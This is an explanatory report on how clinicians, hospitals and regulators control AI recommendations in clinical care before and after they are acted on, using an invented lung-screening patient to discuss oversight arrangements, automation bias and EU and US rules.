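# Human control over AI recommendations in clinical decisions, before and after they are acted on

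## What it means to control an AI recommendation before and after it is acted on

Clinical AI is software that applies patterns learned from past patients' data to a current patient and produces an output for a clinician, such as a probability, a warning, a mark on an image or a draft diagnosis. This report calls any such output a *recommendation* if it is intended to shape a clinical decision. The software rarely treats patients itself. A doctor or nurse reads the recommendation and decides what to do, and regulators, professional bodies and manufacturers rely on that person to catch the software's errors. People disagree about whether this amounts to control. Much of the dispute is about how much a hospital has to settle before treatment starts and how much it can safely leave until afterwards.

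### The tools and what clinicians do with them

A *risk score* is a number, such as the chance that a patient in the emergency department will need intensive care within a day. The doctor uses it to decide whom to see first or whom to keep overnight. An *alert* is a message that interrupts the clinician. For example, a warning about possible sepsis appears on the nurse's screen when a patient's readings cross a threshold, and the nurse acts on it or closes it. An *image reader* analyses a scan, a photograph or a tissue slide and marks what looks abnormal, and the radiologist or pathologist compares the marks with what they see. A *language model* produces text. A general practitioner might ask one for a list of possible diagnoses or a draft treatment plan, and then has to check the answer against the patient's record. This takes longer than checking a mark on an image, because any sentence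 could be wrong.

Outside scrutiny of these tools is uneven. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, points out that diagnostic AI in radiology counts as medical device software, but the emergency risk scores that hospitals often build themselves frequently escape regulation, as do the general-purpose language models now used in primary care. In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on its inputs. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that works out the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule is a device because it analyses a medical image. A program that uses only ordinary medical information can fall outside the definition if, among other conditions, the health professional can independently review the basis of the advice and need not rely primarily on it. The law therefore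 assumes that a tool needs less checking by the regulator when a clinician can see the reasons for its advice.

### One patient and five points of control

Ruth Hallam is an invented patient in an ordinary situation. She is 63, a former smoker, and has a yearly chest CT scan in a lung cancer screening programme to check for nodules, small spots in the lung that are usually harmless and occasionally an early cancer. Her hospital uses an image reader that finds nodules, measures them and compares them with the previous year's scan.

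Control over Ruth's scan begins before she has it, when the hospital chooses an AI product, because products differ in what they can detect and assess. Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, examined 16 lung-nodule products certified for sale in Europe. Fourteen detect and measure the common types of nodule, 12 assess growth, 9 estimate the risk of malignancy, and none handles cystic lesions or lesions inside the airways. If Ruth has one of those lesions, none of these products would mark it. Six of the 16 products had no peer-reviewed studies. Of the 60 studies on the others, 4 tested the AI prospectively and none measured what happened to patients.

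A hospital therefore cannot choose from the literature alone and has to test the tool on its own scans. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes how to do this. It is professional guidance, which the College expressly does not offer as a legal standard of care. The College's council approved it at the 2026 annual meeting, according to the American College of Radiology's *First practice parameter for imaging AI*. A governance group that includes at least one imaging physician and excludes the manufacturer oversees the choice and agrees in advance what performance would be good enough. Radiologists then run the tool on local images from different machines and of varying quality, sometimes on a system cut off from patient care. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, explain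 that local testing is needed because accuracy depends on the hospital's scanners, protocols and patients as well as the model, so a model that did well elsewhere may do worse here. They compare this to antibiotic resistance, which hospitals track locally because another hospital's figures may be misleading. If the tests go badly, the hospital loses some money and staff time but can still reject the tool before using it in patient care.

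A reader of this kind typically scores each suspicious spot and marks only those above a set threshold. In a made-up example, 1,000 people have scans and 50 of them have a nodule that needs follow-up. At a low threshold, the tool flags 45 of the 50, along with 190 of the 950 who don't, so roughly one flag in five is right. At a higher threshold, it flags 40 of the 50 and only 76 of the others, so about one flag in three is right. The higher threshold saves the radiologists a good deal of work, but the tool misses five more people who needed follow-up.

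No threshold is right for every site. At a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have such a nodule, more than half of the flags at the low threshold would be right if the rates of detection and false alarm stayed the same. This is why Awais and Rehman warn hospitals against treating the vendor's setting as the best one for every site. Who may change the threshold depends on the product and the hospital's rules. Awais and Rehman expect every hospital to validate a tool locally. They consider adjusting the threshold permissible where the product's specifications allow it, but they expect that retraining the model will almost always require the vendor and a regulatory review. A hospital can reverse a bad threshold in minutes for future scans, but this doesn't help the people whose scans the tool has already passed over unless someone runs those scans again.

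Then Ruth has her scan. The tool marks a 9 mm nodule in the upper lobe of her right lung and reports that it has grown since last year. The radiologist sees the number of nodules, the lobe and images where each appears, and their average diameter and volume. This is roughly the output that Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026) describe in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* for an AI reader used at their institution. The radiologist can now accept, modify or override the recommendation, the three options listed in the American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions*.

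In Ruth's case the growth is an error. The software has matched her nodule to a different, smaller one on last year's scan, and the real nodule has not changed. A radiologist who opens the old scan and compares the two will see the error and probably recommend another scan later, but one who doesn't may send her for a biopsy. The American College of Radiology wants this decision made by a physician who could do the job without the AI and who is also trained to judge the tool's output. The chest physician who receives the report can also question it, and Ruth can refuse the biopsy or ask for a second opinion, since, as Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) put it, healthcare decisions belong to patients. The recommendation can still be fully reversed at this point because nothing has been done to her.

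Suppose, though, that the radiologist accepts the growth finding. Ruth has a needle biopsy, part of her lung collapses (a known complication), and the laboratory finds no cancer. Any review starts only at this point. The radiologist can correct the report, colleagues can discuss the case, and the hospital's safety staff can decide whether to report it to the regulator as a possible device problem. The American College of Radiology recommends that hospitals log every acceptance, rejection and override in a standard form so that they can learn from such cases. Awais and Rehman concede that an expert panel can't realistically review every scan, and they suggest sampling the informative ones: disagreements between radiologist and AI, overrides, and missed findings that later came to light. Review can remove a false statement from Ruth's record and stop further treatment based on it, but it can't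 undo the biopsy. If the tool and the radiologist had both missed a cancer, treatment could still begin once somebody noticed, but it would be months late, and there might be no biopsy or complaint to prompt a review.

Finally, control extends to the tool itself. Suppose the review finds three more patients with mismatched nodules, all scanned since the hospital upgraded its CT machine. Such changes are one cause of *drift*, a gradual decline in a model's performance, and the American College of Radiology advises continuous monitoring for it. The hospital can switch off the growth comparison, go back to an earlier version or withdraw the product, and the manufacturer can repair it. The College also recommends deciding beforehand who has the authority to take a tool offline, and training staff to work without it. A radiologist who suspects a fault at seven in the evening needs to know whom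 to ring. Withdrawing the tool comes too late to help Ruth, but it protects later patients, and the hospital can recheck the scans it has read since the upgrade and call off any biopsies still to come.

### Where "before" ends and "after" begins

*Ex-ante control* is the control people exercise before anyone acts on a recommendation, and *ex-post control* is the control they exercise afterward. In Ruth's case, the biopsy separates the two. Ex-ante control includes choosing the tool, setting its threshold and accepting or rejecting its output. Ex-post control includes reviewing her case, correcting her record, withdrawing the tool and holding someone to account for what happened.

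An override comes after the AI's output but before that output has harmed the patient, so it can accurately be described as control either after or before the fact. Two people who disagree about whether "control after the fact" is enough may simply be counting from different events. This report counts from the action, which makes an override a form of ex-ante control, because a radiologist who rejects the growth finding prevents the biopsy, while a committee that rejects it a month later can only respond to a biopsy that has already been done.

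Much of the literature does not clearly specify when control takes place. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) reviewed 42 publications that apply the idea of meaningful human control to health. This idea roughly requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to a responsible person. Of the 168 passages they coded, the timing of control was vague, implicit or missing in 146, while 12 described prospective control, 8 continuous control and 3 retrospective control. Hille and colleagues propose distinguishing between enabling, exercising and evaluating control, and stress that these feed into one another and have no fixed order.

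Whether a control is ex-ante or ex-post depends on which recommendation and which patient it is considered for. At Ruth's hospital, withdrawing the tool is ex-post control for Ruth and ex-ante control for the next patient scanned.

Some outputs also take effect before any clinician has judged them. Some image-reading tools only reorder the radiologist's worklist, moving suspected emergencies to the top. By the time the radiologist opens the first scan, another patient's scan has already been delayed. Hospitals can also let AI results go straight into the medical record, and the American College of Radiology asks them to consider whether patients will see those results online. If Ruth reads "nodule, growing" on her phone in the morning, before a radiologist has looked at the scan, an override that afternoon can't undo the effect it has already had on her.

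Opacity makes an AI recommendation harder to control both before and after it is acted on. Many image-reading tools are neural networks whose output nobody can trace back to a reason that a clinician would recognise. Ethicists and lawyers have argued that this makes it very hard to assess the risks of such a system in advance or to prove afterwards whose mistake caused a particular injury. The growth error in Ruth's case is a mild example, because anyone can check it against last year's scan. If the tool had instead given her nodule a 70% chance of being malignant, there would be no comparable way to check the number. Before the biopsy, the radiologist could only weigh it against their own impression. Afterwards, an investigator would struggle to tell whether the fault lay in the training data, the threshold or the radiologist's reading, a difficulty that liability law also has to deal with.

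### How much of the work a human reviews

Hospitals can also vary how many recommendations a person looks at. AMIA's *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* distinguishes three arrangements.

With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews each recommendation before it is acted on, as at Ruth's hospital. When that person is a clinician, the arrangement is usually called *clinician in the loop*. With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts by itself while a person supervises and steps in if needed. For example, the tool might send out "no nodule" reports without prior review while a radiologist watches and can halt the reports or pull out a scan. With a *human out of the loop*, the AI decides and acts, and nobody reviews the case. An *autonomous AI* is a system whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case, even if someone supervises it from a distance.

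Real products combine these forms of control. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* examines a prostate MRI platform that rules out some scans itself and sends uncertain ones to a person. Its users must also be able to override the AI and send any scan to a radiologist, for instance when the image is poor. The paper derives this from the European Union's AI Act, which requires qualified people with the means to intervene.

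AMIA holds that the need for human oversight rises with the risk of harm, and it wants the strictest regulatory scrutiny for systems that act without a clinician. It also warns that a clinician's check of the output is not sufficient oversight. An arrangement can be called "human in the loop" even when the review is poor, as it may be when a radiologist has forty seconds per scan. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen list four things that a reviewer needs before their judgement protects patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. An employer has to supply three of the four.

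### Relying on a tool too much, too little and well

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. Janhonen and colleagues describe it as letting the system replace one's own judgement and search for information. They distinguish it from *automation complacency*, the mistaken assumption that a system is running smoothly, which leads people to stop watching it.

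The bias produces two kinds of error, according to the software company Enzyme's summary of earlier FDA guidance, which has since been replaced. An *error of commission* is following wrong advice, as when the radiologist sends Ruth for a biopsy because the tool wrongly reported growth. An *error of omission* is failing to act because no advice came, as when the radiologist overlooks a nodule in Ruth's left lung because the tool didn't mark it. The FDA also thought the bias more likely when software offers a single answer instead of a list. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA still warns that clinicians may rely too heavily on software, particularly when time is short, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

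*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when one knows it is more accurate. For example, a radiologist might dismiss a tool's correct flag because they remember two false alarms from last week, even though the tool has a better record than they do.

*Appropriate reliance* is following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. In Ruth's case that means accepting that she has a 9 mm nodule and rejecting the claim that it has grown.

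A hospital cannot tell from an override rate alone whether clinicians rely on an AI tool appropriately. Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no answer on 100 scans and gets 95 right, and two radiologists each override it five times. The first overrides the five wrong answers and makes no errors. The second overrides five right answers and keeps the five wrong ones, making ten errors, twice as many as the tool would have made alone. Both have an override rate of 5%. To tell them apart, the hospital has to find out afterwards what the patients had. Evaluating how well clinicians control recommendations before acting on them therefore requires some work afterwards.

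People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about where control should lie. One view is that a clinician must decide every case, because only someone who knows the patient and answers for the outcome can judge whether a recommendation fits. A second is that busy clinicians cannot be the safeguard, so developers, regulators and hospitals must make sure a tool is safe before clinicians see its output. A third is that some AI decisions are reliable enough to take effect without review and be checked only afterwards. A fourth is that control depends on the whole system, including the people in it, rather than on any particular moment. The system must respond to the reasons that matter for the patient, and someone must understand it and answer for what it does.

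## The view that a clinician must decide every case

People can hold this view without thinking that doctors are better than AI at medicine. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases and health records, and they expect it to keep improving. Their argument is about what doctors do once they have a diagnosis. They published it in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, and UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes it at length.

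Parsons and Rodman think that a choice of treatment, test or follow-up has no correct answer in the sense that a diagnosis does. Whoever makes the choice decides which risks the patient should run. Guidelines and trials describe the people researchers studied, and many patients differ from them. They may have several illnesses or difficult circumstances at home, or want something other than what the trial measured. A good doctor therefore often departs from the technically correct answer, and someone must be accountable for doing so. Parsons and Rodman argue that AI can't be accountable because it has nothing to lose. A doctor who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently, and one who expects to see the patient again also considers whether their relationship would survive each choice if it went badly. They conclude that the clinician's lasting role is accountability,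 or "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty".

Suppose the growth in Ruth Hallam's nodule is real this time, and the usual advice is a biopsy. Ruth has emphysema, which makes a collapsed lung more likely and more dangerous, and she looks after a husband who needs her at home. She would rather have another scan in three months. The images cannot show whether she should wait. If her doctor agrees to wait and the nodule turns out to be an aggressive cancer, the doctor will have to explain to Ruth why waiting seemed reasonable.

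Better AI doesn't weaken this argument, since Parsons and Rodman already grant that the AI may be right about the nodule. But they write that ownership is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out. A radiologist who signs forty reports without thinking about them hasn't owned any of those decisions. It is less clear than they suggest that having something to lose improves decisions, since a doctor who fears blame for a missed cancer may order a biopsy that the patient doesn't need.

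The argument also covers less than "every case", because it is about managing patients and doesn't obviously extend to every output of an image reader. A report of "no nodule" is itself a decision to leave Ruth alone for a year, but the people who set the tool's threshold made most of the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms months earlier, for all patients. Some professional bodies leave room for such cases. The American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) introduced an ethics paper which, according to the medical reference service epocrates, would keep autonomous AI rare and confine it to simple, low-risk decisions, always with a way to bring in a clinician.

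Holders of this view are stricter when the stakes are high. In *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI*, Gallagher and Blakely (2026) describe the rule that Blakely follows as an oncologist. The physician must review every high-stakes order and make the final click that places it, because the order is issued under the physician's name and licence. The rule allows AI to help with the records and the options. The American Medical Association's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* similarly distinguishes a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine.

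### Why the decision cannot pass to a system

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, reach a similar conclusion from an older idea of what a doctor is. They follow Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and philosopher who held that doctors make a public promise, the "act of profession", to use their knowledge for the good of the sick. Pellegrino divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI now helps to answer the first two questions. The third takes practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, because the answer has to fit the patient's values and life as well as the evidence.

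Omeljančiuk and colleagues derive from this three responsibilities that they think only a person can bear. Epistemic responsibility is responsibility for how general knowledge is applied to one individual. A tool can give Ruth's nodule a 70% chance of malignancy, but it can't justify acting on that number in her case. Relational responsibility is the duty to respond to a suffering person who asks for help. Phronetic responsibility is the duty to act rightly in the particular case, which includes noticing when to depart from the usual protocol for the patient's sake.

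An AI system that has Ruth's history and knows about her husband may well propose waiting three months, so it is risky to claim, as Omeljančiuk and colleagues do, that AI cannot recognise when to suspend a protocol. They also infer that AI can't be epistemically superior to clinical reasoning because an accurate prediction is different from a right decision. This doesn't follow, since a tool could estimate the risk better than any doctor and still leave open what to do about it. Their case is stronger where it overlaps with Parsons and Rodman's. A system can make a good proposal, but it has promised Ruth nothing and she can't hold it to account.

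They don't offer these arguments as reasons to avoid AI. If good evidence shows that a tool reduces error in some task, they regard refusing to use it without justification as a professional failing. In their view, the doctor has a duty to consult the tool but not to defer to it.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that people can still be responsible for a medical decision when radiologists, surgeons, nurses and committees all contribute to it, because each person can in principle explain their part and the others can question the explanation. When an opaque model supplies the decisive step, nobody can reconstruct that step. The clinician then has to answer for the outcome without matching insight into, or control over, the system that shaped it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues call this the *responsibility gap*.

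This reply also creates a problem for the view itself, because it is hard to see how putting clinicians in charge restores accountability if they can't account for a recommendation either. Omeljančiuk and colleagues recognise the danger and borrow the phrase "responsibility choreography" for an arrangement in which clinicians keep the blame but lose the power to decide. So they ask hospitals to meet certain conditions first, in addition to having a clinician at the end of the process.

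### What a hospital would have to provide

Omeljančiuk and colleagues set out five requirements. Under the first, the primacy of clinical judgement, a clinician may set aside any recommendation that conflicts with the patient's values, the clinical context or the clinician's own assessment. They reason that someone who can't decline a recommendation can't sensibly answer for its consequences.

Hospitals also must not force automation on clinicians, either by outright compulsion or by making it harder to reject the software's output than to accept it. Software that moves on automatically when a radiologist accepts a finding, but requires a written reason when the radiologist disagrees, biases the decision toward acceptance. The American College of Radiology's advice to log both acceptances and overrides is consistent with this requirement.

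Decisions must also be traceable and, as far as possible, explainable. For AI tools that read images in ways nobody can follow, the paper proposes that the radiologist should at least know how well the tool performed in validation, how it tends to fail and what kinds of people its training data came from. Patients should know when AI contributes to their diagnosis or treatment, and what its limits are.

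The fifth requirement gives clinicians authority over which of the available tools to use in a given case, while the hospital still decides what to buy. It fits poorly with the other requirements. Omeljančiuk and colleagues base the clinician's authority on the patient's dignity, yet they hold that a patient's right to consent to treatment should not extend to limiting the clinician's choice of tools. Ruth would have a right to know that AI helped to read her scan, but not to have a doctor read it without AI. If doctors owe Ruth a human decision, one would expect her to have more say over it.

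These requirements will sometimes conflict with efficiency. The authors argue that efficiency must give way if the clinician can no longer act as a moral agent towards the patient. This test sets no limit on how much efficiency can be lost. In a department with a six-week backlog, slower reading makes other patients wait longer, and doctors have obligations to those patients too.

AMIA agrees that people with the right knowledge should make the final clinical choices, but its proposed policies rely much less on the doctor at the point of care. It thinks it unrealistic to expect clinicians, who train in medicine and not in computing, to understand an algorithm well enough to overrule it. It therefore divides the role of the human in the loop among four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help build and refine the tool. In the clinical loop, someone accepts, modifies or overrides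 an output. In the governance loop, an institution decides which tools to deploy and on what evidence. In the learning loop, someone watches for drift and takes responsibility when the model changes. AMIA also wants tools to carry something like a drug label, with indications and contraindications, and wants people to review the system's explanations instead of leaving that entirely to a second AI. Ruth's radiologist takes part only in the clinical loop. AMIA would leave the final decision on her scan to the radiologist but would also rely on the other three loops to keep her safe.

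### How far the rules go

The World Health Organization includes human autonomy among its ethical principles for AI in health. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes this principle as requiring AI systems to preserve clinicians' capacity for independent judgement and leave the final decision to humans. Of the rules discussed here, it comes closest to requiring a clinician to decide every case. But it is ethical guidance, not law, and "humans" could mean the patient as well as the doctor.

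The European Union's AI Act is law and is more specific. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Article 14(4), which Omeljančiuk and colleagues quote, lists what those people must be able to do.

The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations. Ruth's radiologist, for example, would need to know that the tool doesn't handle cystic lesions. The Act also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, but only requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues object that awareness doesn't prevent the bias, since a warning does little when accepting the output is the easiest thing to do. The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A radiologist who reads "70%" should know what that probability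 refers to and which patients it applies to.

The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Disregarding and overriding count as ex-ante control in this report. Reversing can happen after someone has acted on the output, so the provision can also cover ex-post control. Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, as Ruth's hospital would by switching off the growth comparison.

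None of this obliges a clinician to decide every case. Article 14 concerns what the overseer can do. Under its wording, a hospital could arguably comply by having one radiologist supervise a stream of automatic reports, provided the radiologist had the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires. Omeljančiuk and colleagues complain that the Act doesn't give clinical judgement precedence over the AI's output. They add that even if a developer builds a good override button into a system, the hospital can still make it burdensome to use, because departing from the output takes more time and may mean more tests.

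These duties do not apply yet either. The EU postponed them in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was in force by the end of July according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the lack of technical standards as one reason. The European standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, must now comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover has until 2 August 2028, and Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* puts most AI-enabled medical devices in this group. As of December 2026, the maker of Ruth's image reader therefore has another 20 months to comply.

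In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from these duties. The devices would have stayed within the Act but outside its high-risk requirements, and the Commission would have kept the power to impose particular requirements later, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. The Council and the Parliament agreed in May 2026 not to make this exemption, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. The wider revision of device law that contained the proposal was still unfinished in late November, when Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the Parliament would vote on it in December.

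American law also uses the clinician's judgement to decide which software to regulate. Congress wrote the independent-review test into device law in 2016, and the FDA's 2026 guidance applies it. The test applies to the software, so a program can meet it by showing the reasons for its recommendations, even if the doctors who use it never read them. Doctors are least likely to read them when time is short. The exemption from regulation doesn't cover Ruth's image reader, however clearly it shows its reasons.

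### A safer decision, or one the patient is owed

People who hold this view often make two claims together. The *safety claim* is that patients suffer less harm when a clinician decides. The *duty claim* is that doctors owe patients a human decision, whatever its effect on accuracy.

Doctors don't always distinguish the two. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, analysed interviews with 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital, who thought aloud about 30 statements describing what a hypothetical decision-support system might do. Many were happy to delegate a good deal of work but wanted final responsibility to stay with the physician. Some wanted to remain in control. Others thought that a doctor must know what is going on, and would follow the AI if they got a good enough explanation. A third group felt that the system would otherwise ignore their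 professional autonomy. They almost never made an explicit ethical argument, even about the patient's autonomy. One physician did give a safety-related reason, which was that the AI might recommend the best-researched treatment when the patient would do better with the one that this doctor performs best. The study comes from a single hospital whose doctors had little experience of such systems, so it is weak evidence about doctors in general, but it gives some support to the suspicion that the view appeals partly because doctors dislike taking orders from a computer.

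The safety claim is empirical, so evidence that clinicians often miss the AI's errors, or that their overrides make decisions worse, would count against it. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites studies reporting that language models outperform physicians at diagnosis, test selection and treatment recommendations. A doctor's incentives may also distort the decision. In an example in BMJ Future Health (2026), an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be benign, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. The doctor can accept the warning, which may lead to needless care, or override it, which means justifying the decision to forgo a biopsy and risking liability if the AI was right.

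In reply to the objection that clinicians make mistakes anyway, Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that the weaknesses behind those mistakes persist when doctors use AI and incline them to rely on it too much. This is a good reason to doubt that adding software will make a tired doctor careful. But it does not show that a doctor with AI does better than AI alone, and a critic could take it as a reason to remove the doctor.

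People who hold this view can also question how accuracy is measured. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, requires that at least 10% of the cells in the marrow be abnormal plasma cells, and Gitau points out that experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells count. A tool that scores 94% has agreed with somebody's labels 94% of the time. The warning is fair, but it also applies to accuracy figures for doctors.

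None of this evidence affects the duty claim. A defendant is entitled to a hearing even when the proof is overwhelming and the hearing won't change the verdict, and a patient might be entitled to a doctor's judgement in the same way. The more serious objections to the claim are moral. If doctors owe the decision to Ruth, she should normally be able to release them from it, and some patients may prefer a fast automatic result. The duty could also lead to more missed diagnoses. Suppose that, among 10,000 people, clinicians who decide every case miss 30 cancers, while the AI alone would miss 20. Anyone who holds the duty claim strictly must accept ten more missed cancers for the sake of something that all 10,000 people are owed. Few people would hold to the duty no matter how many more cancers were missed, and anyone who says that it lapses when the number gets too high has made accuracy relevant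 again.

Another objection is that the human decision is often a formality. Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that a duty can be real even if people often perform it badly. Surgeons sometimes obtain consent by handing over a form minutes before an operation, and the usual conclusion is that they should explain the operation properly, not that patients are owed no explanation. Omeljančiuk and colleagues use their five requirements to try to define what performing the duty properly means when AI is involved. Parsons and Rodman build the standard into their definition of ownership by requiring that the clinician still reason about the decision.

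The reply supports the duty claim but not the safety claim. A regulator that exempts a program because clinicians can review its reasons is relying on them to do so, and a duty to review doesn't protect a patient if nobody carries it out. The reply also commits people who hold this view to more than they may want. If a hospital says it owes Ruth a doctor's considered judgement, but she rarely gets one because its radiologists have forty seconds per scan, it has to give them more time or tell her that she is getting the AI's decision with a doctor's signature on it.

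## The view that safety must be settled before the clinician sees the output

Giving radiologists more than forty seconds per scan would help if hospitals could spare the time. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think it is unsafe to rely on clinicians to catch a tool's mistakes, because clinicians already treat patients at the limits of their time and attention. Their example is an endocrinologist who must accept or override an AI warning about what looks like a benign thyroid cyst.

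A needless biopsy harms the patient, while overriding the warning brings the doctor paperwork and legal risk, so a tired doctor has a reason to accept a warning they doubt. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that it can't serve as a failsafe. The endocrinologist did not create this dilemma. If the tool often mistakes cysts for cancer, its developer or the hospital could have found this by testing it on scans with known diagnoses. They could then have fixed it, or stopped it from assessing cysts, before any doctor saw a warning.

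Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, divides the governance of medical AI among central bodies (such as the FDA), the hospital, and the individual provider, and argues that the provider is poorly prepared for their large share. In an interview with Michigan Law, where he is a professor, Price adds that the expert may not be there, a problem that better training wouldn't solve. A tool that does some of an ophthalmologist's work could bring eye care to a town that has no ophthalmologist, but not if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer.

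### When a human check makes a bad tool acceptable

A weak safeguard can do harm if people approve a tool because of it. Green (2022) makes this argument about governments in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require. The policies nevertheless make flawed tools look safe enough to adopt, and they shift blame from the leaders who chose a tool to the staff who use it.

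Police in Detroit, for example, arrested a man because of a false match from facial recognition software. The software's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they put the system into use.

Green also thinks the overseer's task is close to impossible. Organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. If an agency wouldn't trust a tool without frequent overrides, Green advises the agency to improve the tool or stop using it.

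Some of this argument applies poorly to medicine. A radiologist who is less accurate than a tool overall can still catch some of its errors, such as when the software matches Ruth Hallam's nodule to the wrong one on last year's scan. Many critics of facial recognition would also object to it even if it were accurate, whereas few people object to finding cancers.

Green's point about approval does apply here. The Medical Republic's *How the TGA can enable safe AI in healthcare* proposes that Australia's device regulator exempt AI software that meets set criteria for keeping a clinician in the loop. The criteria include identifying AI output clearly, letting clinicians change or delete it, and recording both the suggestion and the final decision. The article argues that this would formalise safety without weakening it, and would bring tools that doctors already use, such as AI scribes, under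 clearer oversight. The records would be useful, but a product could meet all these conditions while clinicians missed most of its errors. Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that regulators assume a human check doesn't work until whoever proposes it shows that it does.

A Lancet viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues makes a similar complaint about healthcare. According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), it describes human oversight as serving "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". Neither this argument nor Green's implies that algorithms should run alone. Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must first justify its use of the algorithm in writing and provide evidence that the planned human checks work. The public or an accountable body must then approve the plan.

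### What a hospital has to settle first

Settling safety in advance begins with choosing which tasks to give the tool. Green asks how much individual discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool has proved reliable, the tool can handle most of the task, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless studies show that the tool improves their decisions. Measuring Ruth's nodule takes little discretion, but deciding whether she should have a biopsy when she would rather wait takes a lot, so studies would have to show that even an excellent tool improves that decision.

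A British white paper proposes a similar limit. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) argues that tools should give clinicians information, such as a risk score, but no advice on treatment, at least until the law on defective products can deal with AI. It draws on a study in which 21 doctors in diabetes and obstetrics held mock consultations with actors. The researchers wrote the tool's answers in advance and compared six arrangements, ranging from no AI to a chatbot that agreed a plan with the patient for the doctor to sign off. Each doctor worked through three cases, and in one case per specialty the tool's advice, where it gave any, contradicted clinical guidance.

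The doctors generally preferred the version that showed them relevant figures, such as the risk of uterine rupture, and left the decision to them. In one obstetric case, the tool suggested a vaginal birth for a woman whose scar made it unsafe. A doctor said this "made me second guess myself quite a lot".

The study measured what doctors like, so it can't show whether patients would do better. The line between information and advice is also less firm than it looks. One doctor felt "a bit guilty" about disagreeing with the tool, though the paper's labelling indicates that this doctor had used the version without recommendations. Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals that a diagnostic tool becomes a source of treatment advice once a protocol ties its results to an action. If the hospital's rule is to biopsy every nodule with a risk above 60%, a figure of 70% on the screen amounts to advice to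 biopsy.

Then someone has to check whether the tool works on the hospital's own patients. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), which summarises Price's argument, describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospital where its developers built it but failed at other hospitals. It had learned to detect features of the original hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray could hardly discover this, because it shows only when results are compared across many patients. That is a good reason to give the job to hospitals and developers.

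Testing the software alone is not enough if clinicians will use it. Green wants developers to test people and the algorithm together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners, before anyone relies on the combination. Price also wants developers to test how tools perform with minimal oversight by clinicians, since some of the places that need them have little medical expertise. A tool that does well alongside experienced radiologists may do badly in a clinic with one nurse.

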